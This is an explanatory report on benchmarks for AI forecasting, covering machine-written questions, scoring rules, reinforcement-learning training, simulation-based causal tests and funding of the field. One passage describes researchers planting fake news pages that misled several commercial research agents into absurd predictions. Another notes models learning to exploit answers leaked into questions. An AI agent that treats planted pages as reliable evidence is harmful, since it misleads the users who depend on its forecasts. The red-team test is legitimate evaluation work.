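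If such a lead appeared in several seasons and kept growing as models improved, it would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If the AI systems instead levelled off near the human score while still improving at other tasks, the prediction would look right. Alexander expects a good indication by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later.

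## Questions written by machines: larger tests and training data

The best forecasters now perform so similarly that telling them apart takes hundreds or thousands of questions, and people write and settle questions slowly. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, hired an expert forecaster to settle 100 questions carefully. Even with AI tools, the forecaster took 13 minutes per question on average, and up to 55 for the hardest. At that average pace, one person would need about eight weeks of full-time work to settle 1,500 questions. Writing good questions is also difficult, and Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its own.

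Templates like ForecastBench's are much faster, but they produce many questions of the same kind, and questions with related outcomes give less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

### Why similar questions count for less

Suppose researchers compare two forecasters by the difference between their scores, averaged over n questions. If the difference has a standard deviation of σ on each question, and a correlation of ρ between any two questions, then

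variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent questions, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. So n correlated questions are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones:

| Correlation between questions | What 100 questions are worth | What 1,000 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between questions is 0.5, 100 questions give about as much information as two independent ones, and another 900 add almost nothing. The correlation could be that high if every question were about whether a different company's shares would rise this month. If the whole market rose, the more optimistic forecaster would score better on most of the questions.

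Wilson and Bash explain that Metaculus gives some questions in its bot tournaments a weight below 1 because their outcomes are related. This stops one topic from dominating the ranking, but it doesn't provide the missing information.

### How FutureSearch's software writes a question

With support from the funder Coefficient Giving, FutureSearch built a system that writes varied questions without templates. The system produced the 1,499 questions that the company used to make BTF-2.

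The system started from 2,000 recent news articles and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 index. Without such material, language models tend to repeat themselves or suggest topics too broad for a precise question. Drawing on each text, an agent searched the web and proposed a few rough questions, 14,073 in total. In earlier trials without search, models had proposed questions that made no sense, such as whether a space mission already postponed to 2026 would launch by the end of 2025.

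A second agent turned each rough question into a full one with resolution criteria. Most of its instructions were about avoiding disputes. For example, a question on whether Putin and Zelensky will meet has to define a meeting. "War" between China and Taiwan is hard to define, so the instructions suggest asking about something countable, such as whether more than ten missiles are fired within 24 hours. The agent also had to choose numerical thresholds that made the outcome as uncertain as possible.

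Three more agents graded each question. The first assessed whether research and good judgment would improve a forecast, the second looked for ambiguity, and the third assessed whether software could settle the question. FutureSearch kept only questions that got the top grade from all three. After the software removed duplicates, about one in nine drafts remained.

In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

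### Checks on the questions and answers

Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 112, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The expert who resolved 100 questions by hand disagreed with the software on four. The software had recorded the wrong answer to two of them and had answered two that it should have annulled. In all, three of the 100 questions needed annulling. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that 3.9% of the software's questions need annulling, and conclude that it does better than Metaculus, where the figure is 8%. But their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the software may do no better than Metaculus. They estimate that the software resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

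The software has particular trouble establishing that something obscure did not happen. Every newspaper would have reported a US attack on Greenland, but far fewer would report that the US Treasury had added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Checking the list means searching the Treasury's database, and most agents can't fill in a search form. The Gemini agents got the sanctions question wrong.

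FutureSearch also had a model compare 180 pairs of questions, each pair on the same topic. The model rated 70% of the pairs completely different and found no duplicates. This comparison measures overlap in subject matter, but differently worded questions can still have related outcomes. Four of the published examples ask about the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season: whether it would have at least 15 named storms, have at least four major hurricanes, reach a high total of storm energy, and be officially described as above normal. Two others depended on the same launch of Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. Because some outcomes are related, the confidence intervals for the models' scores are probably a little too narrow.

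| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 |
| Always answering 29%, the base rate | 0.207 | |

All five models are now old, but they finished in the order one would expect from a good test. The newest came first, and each larger model beat the smaller one from the same family. The top three all used research that GPT-5 had collected, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead seems to come from better judgment of the evidence.

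Gemini 3 Pro both forecast and resolved the questions, so misreading a question the same way in both roles would count in its favour. But only about two answers per 100 questions were wrong, so this is unlikely to explain much of its 0.015 lead over GPT-5.

### FutureX: new questions every day

FutureX, which ByteDance built with researchers from three universities, takes its questions from 195 websites. In the original version (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, *FutureX*, 2025), 25 models and agents received 70 to 100 new questions a day and had up to 30 minutes for each. The questions resolved within about a week, and software collected the answers from the same websites, succeeding more than 97% of the time. By 2026, teams were submitting their own forecasts for a weekly set of questions, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026).

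Software creates most FutureX questions by filling in templates. One template is for questions about which car will hold a given rank on a Chinese car website, and the software can change the rank, the chart and the date. To limit repetition, it takes at most one question per template each day. It also discards most yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, because guessing gets half of them right.

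FutureX asks for answers without probabilities. On a single-choice question, an agent gets one point for the right option and none for a wrong one. Rankings earn partial credit. For a number, the score is

score = max(0, 1 − ((Y − Ŷ)/σ)²)

where Y is the true value, Ŷ is the forecast and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the previous seven days. An agent that misses by more than σ gets nothing. The overall score gives 40% of the weight to the hardest of four levels, which consists of open-ended questions about fast-changing quantities.

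This formula can give good forecasts low scores. Suppose a share price moves at random each day, so that the best forecast for next week is today's price. After a week, the price will have moved by more than σ about two-thirds of the time, and the best forecast will score only about 0.2 on average. Low scores on the hardest level therefore reflect the scoring formula as well as the agents' ability.

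In the summer of 2025, 40 professionals from finance, accounting and consulting outscored the agents on three of the four levels. The two groups did not answer exactly the same questions, and those agents are now well out of date.

Zeng and colleagues also built fake news pages for five questions and tested whether the pages could mislead four commercial research agents. With one page, they tried to get the agents to predict an NBA title for the Utah Jazz, an unlikely winner, or for the Shanghai Sharks, who don't play in the NBA. The pages never misled Google's agent, but they misled the agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba in all five tests, although these three also read other sources.

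A real attacker would have a harder task than the researchers, who put the fake page's address in the question and called it breaking news because a new page was unlikely to turn up in a search. If a page failed, they had a model rewrite it and tried again. The experiment is good evidence that these agents trusted pages a user recommended. It does not show that agents would find a fake page in their own searches, though anyone with a large bet on a prediction market would have a reason to try planting one.

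### MiniBench: faster and noisier

Metaculus runs *MiniBench*, a series of two-week tournaments, so that bot developers can try a new idea and see a score within weeks instead of waiting for a four-month season to end. Each tournament has $1,000 in prizes and about 60 questions, which software writes and resolves. Metaculus accepts some loss of question quality in exchange for faster feedback, and expects the results to be "slightly noisier".

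The small number of questions is probably a bigger source of noise than their quality. If the gap between two bots varies as much from question to question as the one between the bot team and the Pros did in spring 2026, the standard error of their average difference is

18 / √60 ≈ 2.3 points

An improvement of two points per question would usually be undetectable in a single round. A year of back-to-back rounds would reduce the standard error to about 0.5, but the developer would have to leave the bot unchanged all year, which defeats the purpose of quick feedback. MiniBench is therefore best for finding bugs and large mistakes.

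### How a settled question trains a model

Once the answer to a question is known, developers can also use the question to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model reasons through the question several times and gives a forecast each time. Software scores each forecast against the outcome, and this score is the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

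Suppose a model forecasts the same event four times, giving it chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, the forecasts receive −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, for an average of −0.30. The algorithm makes the reasoning behind the last two forecasts more likely, because their rewards are above the average, and the reasoning behind the first two less likely.

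If the event's true chance was only 30%, this was the wrong lesson. Only the outcomes of many other questions can correct it, so this kind of training needs a lot of questions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from rewarding forecasts that are close to the price on heavily traded markets. A price is a less noisy target than a single outcome, but a model trained on it also learns the market's mistakes.

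### Training on 10,000 and 100,000 questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a small model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 questions written by software from Lightning Rod, where three of the researchers worked. The model received news headlines from before each forecast date. It saw the questions in date order and each one only once, because it could have learned the outcomes on a second pass. The researchers tested the model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

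| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.215 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| Trained with about 100,000 more, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

The full method closed about two fifths of the small model's gap to the market and made it better than o1, a leading model of the time that was probably at least ten times larger. It is unclear how much the extra questions helped, because combining seven forecasts would have improved the score by itself. Xu and colleagues warn that gains in this field often have alternative explanations like this, and recommend testing each component separately.

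The experiment also showed how a standard training method can make a model overconfident. The usual algorithm divides the rewards on each question by their standard deviation, so that every question has a similar influence. Suppose a model is choosing between forecasts of 95% and 99% for events whose true chance is 97%. When such an event happens, the 99% forecast gets 0.0024 more reward than the 95% forecast. When it doesn't, the 99% forecast gets 0.0776 less, a difference about 32 times as large. Over many questions, the two forecasts get the same average reward. But after the division, both differences count equally, so training pushes the model towards 99% in 97 cases out of 100.

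With the division, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, including some of exactly 0% and 100%. Without it, only 8% were that extreme. Removing the division also led some answers to mix Chinese with English or break down into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues reduced this by penalizing unreadable text.

### OpenForesight: training on open-ended questions

Yes-or-no questions have a drawback as training data, because a model with bad reasoning will still get about half of them right. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used software to write questions with short, open answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They drafted three questions from each of 248,321 news articles and kept 52,183 questions, which make up the OpenForesight dataset.

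Most of the discarded drafts had no clear answer in the article or were weaker than another question from the same article. Many also contained the answer in their own text, a flaw found in over 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for such hints. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

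The choice of reward also affected how often the model guessed. The model gave an answer and its confidence q. Under a version of the Brier score, a right answer scored 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scored −q². A correct guess on a hard question, made with 10% confidence, scored only 0.19, and the model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues cut this to about 4% by adding one point for every correct answer. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its true confidence.

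The final model had 8 billion parameters. On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, though some larger models answered correctly more often.

Training questions go out of date, just as test questions do. *AlphaBet* (2026) needed a newly written set of 52,183 questions, with outcomes from August 2025 to February 2026, to compare its method with OpenForesight's.

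### Whether the gains carry over

Training on one kind of question does not always help with another. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on open-ended questions, it did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A mixture of the two worked best, so they added 2,000 Metaculus questions to the final training set. Training improved the final model's performance on Metaculus questions, but it still trailed a few larger models.

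Some gains appeared on tests that the team had not written. On 86 questions from FutureX, the trained model was more accurate than the larger models in the comparison, though with so few questions, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points. The model also became better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science that don't involve forecasting, so it may have learned something general about how confident to be in its answers.

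A model can also improve its score just by learning how often the answer is Yes. On FutureSearch's machine-written questions, 29% of the events happened, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. An average forecast that is 11 points too high adds at least 0.11², or about 0.012, to the Brier score. Training on similar questions could remove that error without teaching the model anything about individual events, and the gain would disappear on a set where 40% of events happen.

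A held-out test won't reveal this lean toward No if its questions come from the same source as the training questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which uses questions from Lightning Rod's software, 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes. By contrast, questions that software writes from news reports after the event mostly resolve Yes, because reporters write about things that happened. To counter this, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used a model to change the people, companies or places in some of its questions.

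Live benchmarks with their own question writers would better test whether gains carry over, but only if both the trained and untrained versions take part. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports a trained agent's results from three weekly rounds of FutureX in September 2026, but the agent's developers did not enter the untrained version. They also left that version out of their ForecastBench results, because forecasts made after the deadline could have used outcomes found through search. Neither set of results therefore shows how much the training helped.

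## Conditional, causal and long-range questions, and forecasts of AI progress

Most benchmark questions are about whether something will happen in the next few weeks or months, but a government considering a vaccine mandate needs to know how many people will die with it and how many without it. Good Judgment complained that ForecastBench covers the wrong topics. Even a question on the right topic can be unhelpful for a decision if it doesn't compare the outcomes of the different options.

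A conditional question asks how likely Y is if X happens, and a causal question asks whether X would make Y more likely. Alexander illustrates the difference by asking whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 congressional elections. A bad economy in 2026 would turn voters against the party in power and might last into 2027. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 equally likely futures, in which the election result has no effect on the economy.

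| Economy before the election | Election result | Futures | Futures with a slump the next year | Chance of a slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Opposition wins | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Weak | Opposition loses | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Strong | Opposition wins | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Strong | Opposition loses | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| **Either** | **Opposition wins** | **50** | **25** | **50%** |
| **Either** | **Opposition loses** | **50** | **10** | **20%** |

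The last two rows are correct conditional forecasts, and an insurer could use them. But a voter might conclude from them that electing the opposition makes a slump two and a half times as likely, which is false. For a given state of the economy, the election result makes no difference. To get the causal answer, a forecaster has to weight each state of the economy by how common it is:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, whoever wins

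Experts Alexander consulted suggested that AI could do this on a larger scale by forecasting every combination of the variables that matter. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for software. The method still fails if the forecaster overlooks an important variable, and Alexander found no studies of how well it works.

In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of frontier models by the end of 2026. The model's forecasts were 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance, reasoning that Congress would act so quickly only after a great shock, which would probably have done the damage too. It attributed the higher risk to that shock rather than to the pause.

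FutureSearch now tells its forecaster to imagine advising a decision-maker in person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The method assumes that one person is deciding, has supplied the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant-maker fits these assumptions much better than Congress does, and FutureSearch did not fix its own example about the pause. It reports that the method seems to work as well as a great human adviser, but it judged this by reading the forecaster's reasoning, not by scoring forecasts.

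Such forecasts are hard to score. A conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If every condition were as unlikely as the pause, a benchmark would need about 67 questions to yield one result on average. Causal questions are even harder to score, because outside randomized experiments nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around late 2025. According to Alexander, who gives no figures, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. Models had also done badly on ForecastBench's paired questions in 2024. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually. They are working on a new test.

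### Replaying a game with one change

In a simulated world, researchers can observe what would have happened if conditions had been different. In 2017 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, proposed scoring people's forecasts about alternative histories by rerunning games of *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applied a similar idea to language models, using Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*.

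Software plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report on each civilization's cities, technology, treasury and wars. It then copies the saved game, makes one change and continues playing. In the first trials, the change either made one civilization a republic or gave it 500 gold. Telling nine models about the change improved their scores by 0.013 to 0.062 on average. These trials were only demonstrations, and chance also affects how a game continues.

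The November edition, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), accounts for chance by replaying each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60. If an event happens in 300 of the replays, its true chance is about 30%. A forecast's error is its squared distance from the true chance, so a 50% forecast of this event has an error of 0.04, whatever happens in any single game.

The researchers asked 24 models for a forecast, told them one true fact about a later part of the game, and asked again. They calculated the correct second answer from the replays in which the fact was true. When the fact should have changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models adjusted it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often adjusted it by the wrong amount, and on average the new fact didn't improve their forecasts. Their average error was 0.119. A forecast based only on how often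 similar events happened in other games had an error of 0.064, and no model beat it.

Conditional reasoning is probably not the main reason for these errors, because the models also scored worse than the base rate on ordinary questions about the game. They were at some disadvantage because they saw only a summary of the position and, where possible, ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Metaculus has found that models forecast better at higher settings.

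The same study tested causal forecasts in a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. Models read a report on the first 20 days and forecast how many new infections there would be if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and their average error was about a quarter of that forecast's. But when the models forecast infections without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations applied to the same report.

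The models had already learned that vaccines prevent infection, so this experiment tested whether they could estimate the size of an effect, not whether they could distinguish cause from correlation. Testing that distinction would require two questions about the same event, one in which it happened by itself and one in which the researchers imposed it. Freeciv makes this comparison possible, but neither edition reports one.

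Simulations also produce enough rare events to test forecasts of them. Lee and colleagues asked models 940 questions about events that had a true chance of 5% or less in an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. The average true chance was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. A live benchmark would take years to collect enough rare events to measure this overestimation.

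It is unclear how well the simulation results apply to real events. The models' ranking in the simulations agrees closely with Metaculus's model leaderboard (a rank correlation of 0.90) but only weakly with ForecastBench (0.37). Much of the agreement may be because some models are better at most things.

### Checking forecasts that nobody can score yet

For questions about the distant future, researchers can at least compare forecasts with one another. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's forecaster gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason.

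Another method is to check whether one forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* does this with ten rules of probability. One rule is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning. If it bet at those odds, a trader could sell it two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the candidate wins and one for 50 cents that pays $1 otherwise. The trader would collect $1.10, pay out $1, and make 10 cents whatever the result.

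The study measures violations by the profit a trader could guarantee under a particular set of betting rules. For an event given probability a and its opposite given probability b, the formula is

violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For answers of 60% and 50%, the formula gives a violation of about 0.010, which the study uses as its threshold for a failed check. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points from 100%, but the violation is 0.057 because the formula penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more.

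Another rule covers conditional forecasts. If a model forecasts a 40% chance of a recession, and a 50% chance that the government will fall if there is a recession, it must forecast a 20% chance that both will happen.

To see whether consistency predicts accuracy, the researchers tested eight models, with various prompts, on two sets of questions with known answers. One set came from Metaculus and Manifold and the other from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

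| Check | Correlation with accuracy, forecasting sites | Correlation with accuracy, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check's strong correlation with accuracy is probably partly luck, since it was the best of ten checks and few models were tested. The combined consistency score predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than a standard language-model exam unrelated to forecasting, whose scores had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with accuracy. A second way of measuring consistency violations gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

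Some of the checks may also have become too easy, and a check that every model passes can't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed the check on opposites in more than half of cases. But de Neufville wrote in August 2026 that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%".

Consistent forecasts can also be wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites and several others. A forecaster who gives AI a 1% chance of some achievement by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2040 is consistent even if AI has almost reached it. Correcting an inconsistency doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. If a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, changing them to 55% and 45% removes the contradiction, but the forecast gets worse if the event happens. The researchers built a forecaster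 that made such corrections automatically. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the corrections, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

The study also includes 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once the questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

### Forecasts of AI progress

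The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved before 2026. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November.

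Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong. The question's wording also matters, and Alexander doesn't give it. In a similar question for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted it, which takes at least two years from publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland explains that he noticed this rule. He gave a 2% chance for 2027 and 40% for 2030, when the panel's median was about 20%. The 2026 proofs can't meet the 2027 deadline, so his 2% will earn a nearly perfect score whether or not he judged AI's mathematical ability correctly. If the question with the 5% forecast had a similar rule, that forecast was too high rather than too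 low.

A wider comparison makes bad luck and wording less plausible as explanations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
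| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most people's. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Problems was about 2054.

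Faster progress raises scores on many tests at once, so these misses may amount to only one or two separate mistakes. But an earlier tournament had a similar result. In 2022 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts on many subjects, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general.

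Forecasters have also sometimes expected too much of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 88%, while the best result was 81%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

### Why forecasters expected too little

Todd attributes his own errors partly to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. After another 18 months, it will reach 10% if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 32% if it keeps doubling.

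AI forecasters also seem to underestimate other quantities that grow. A forecaster's 75th percentile is the value it gives a 25% chance of being exceeded, so only a quarter of outcomes should be higher. In Lee and colleagues' Freeciv games, 56% of outcomes were higher when models forecast 150 turns ahead. For historical measles outbreaks in the US, 82% were higher at 20 weeks. This may help explain why AI forecasters underestimated AI progress, though nobody has tested the connection.

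Habits that work on most questions can also mislead forecasters about AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, which usually continues over a few weeks, but this is poor advice for questions that span several years of rapid progress. Historical base rates can mislead too. Mayland calculated that the Millennium Problems had been around for an average of about 100 years and that only one had been solved, but that record of human work is weak evidence about what AI can do in mathematics.

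Mayland's forecast was higher than the panel's mainly because he took seriously what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025: that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem. In this case the statement was more informative than the base rate, although forecasters have good reason to discount what executives say about their own products.

Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think forecasts of AI have a problem. But if they do, extending recent trends will fix only part of it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who extended trends predicted AI's capabilities well but politics and culture badly. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, was roughly right about the technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Nardo thinks the future of AI increasingly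 depends on such political questions.

Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's forecaster gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander was reluctant to accept these forecasts. His own movement is working for such a treaty, and he still hoped for one, partly because AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. But if Nardo is right, the experts' advantage was in predicting the technology, which gives little reason to trust them over the AI forecasters on a treaty.

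## What the benchmarks have set in motion: grants, prizes, companies and users

Lukas Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought is about "epistemics", meaning how well people and AI systems find out what is true. He thinks this matters a lot because most powerful people don't want AI to cause a catastrophe and would let one happen mainly by misjudging the risk. He would more than halve his estimate of the probability of AI takeover if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

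Researchers can improve AI's judgment directly, or they can encourage others to invest in it and prepare for it by showing early on what it will be able to do. Finnveden thinks a good benchmark does some of both, because developers may keep working to beat it for a long time. He most wants to impress governments and the leading AI companies, because he expects them to have the best access to very powerful AI when it first arrives and especially wants their decisions to be well informed. Early tests would also let AI forecasters, and the organisations that build them, start a track record that others could use to decide how far to trust them.

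Finnveden expects many improvements in forecasting methods to stop mattering within a few years, either because larger models make them unnecessary or because companies with more money do the same work better. For example, forecasting needs agents that can carry out long tasks and use websites, and companies already have strong reasons to build those. But demonstrating a method can still "wake people up" before it becomes obsolete.

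Finnveden was only "somewhat" in favour of this approach. People may judge AI by how clever it seems to them, by its scores on other tests or by how fast it is changing the world, in which case a forecasting result would change few minds. Institutions had also shown little interest in forecasting by humans. Finnveden thought AI forecasting would gain acceptance more easily, partly because AI developers are already used to measuring performance with numbers. He also guessed that professions have felt little pressure to adopt good forecasting habits because these habits don't help outsiders enough to outcompete experienced professionals, but AI will eventually have many other advantages over those professionals.

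### Three grants

Forecasting benchmarks were already receiving grants when Finnveden wrote. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had asked for proposals to test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. In 2024 it gave FutureSearch $606,600 for a free public benchmark of geopolitical forecasting. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $100,000 to work on a forecasting benchmark with Jacob Steinhardt's lab. It classed both grants as work on the risks of advanced AI, so its main aim was probably to find out what agents could do.

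A third grant, of $356,000 in May 2025, paid FutureSearch to automate question writing. The funder calls question writing "a key bottleneck" to the wider adoption of forecasting tools, in a description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*.

| Grant | Probable result | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| $606,600 to FutureSearch, 2024 | Bench to the Future | The same company released it in 2025, but it covers much more than geopolitics |
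| $100,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, 2024 | ForecastBench | Chen Yueh-Han worked on it and on an earlier forecasting paper with Steinhardt |
| $356,000 to FutureSearch, 2025 | The question-writing system behind BTF-2 | Bosse and colleagues name the funder as a supporter |

The smallest grant seems to have had the most visible result, ForecastBench, but it can't have paid for all of it. Karger and colleagues paid forecasters at least $44,000 for the human survey alone. The rest of the grant would have had to cover building the benchmark and running a new round every two weeks. The institute probably got much of the money elsewhere, and might have built ForecastBench without the grant.

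ForecastBench also comes closest to fulfilling Finnveden's hope that a benchmark would inspire work for a long time. It has run for more than two years, and by August 2026 its leaderboard had 273 entries. Bench to the Future's questions have gone out of date twice in that time, so its continued use depends on the question-writing software that the third grant supported. In 2024, Finnveden had recommended building such software, although he worried that the models available then weren't good enough to make it easy. FutureSearch had a working system by late 2025.

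### Prizes and entrants

Metaculus's tournaments give little sign that prize money alone attracts developers. The number of bots stayed around 50 for three seasons, doubled in Q2 2025 and reached 274 in summer 2026. Around the time it first doubled, the prize pool was $30,000 a quarter ($120,000 a year), according to Longterm Wiki. Metaculus now offers about $175,000 a year. Annual prize money has grown by less than half, while the number of bots is six times what it was at the end of 2024.

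These counts include bots that Metaculus runs itself. Metaculus attributes 111 of the 173 bots in spring 2026 to outside developers and 65 to itself. Those two figures add up to three more than the total, but on either figure Metaculus ran more than a third of the bots. Wilson gives only the total for the summer. If Metaculus ran about 65 bots again, outside developers ran roughly 210, nearly twice as many as in the spring. There are fewer developers than bots because some enter more than one. Preseen, for example, had two bots in the spring top ten.

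Taking part has also become easier. Metaculus offers new entrants a 30-minute guide to setting up a bot, and pays for some of their searches and model use, partly with donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Several developers publish their code, including Jan Flatley-Feldman, whose bot came 11th in the spring. A newcomer can copy a good bot and change one part of it. Some of the growth is therefore due to easier entry, and many of the new bots may have taken their makers little time.

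The typical entrant can't expect to earn much. The spring season's $50,000, divided equally among the 111 outside bots, would have come to about $450 each. Even so, seven of the ten best bot makers that season were hobbyists, including two of the top three. In Q2 2025, Metaculus found that the three best outside bot makers were hobbyists or students, who finished just ahead of the startups and other companies.

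The hobbyists are good evidence for Finnveden's claim that benchmarks motivate work. Without a tournament, many of them would probably have built something else, because someone without clients or much money to bet has few other ways to learn whether a forecasting bot is any good and nowhere else to show that it beats a company's.

### Companies and their rankings

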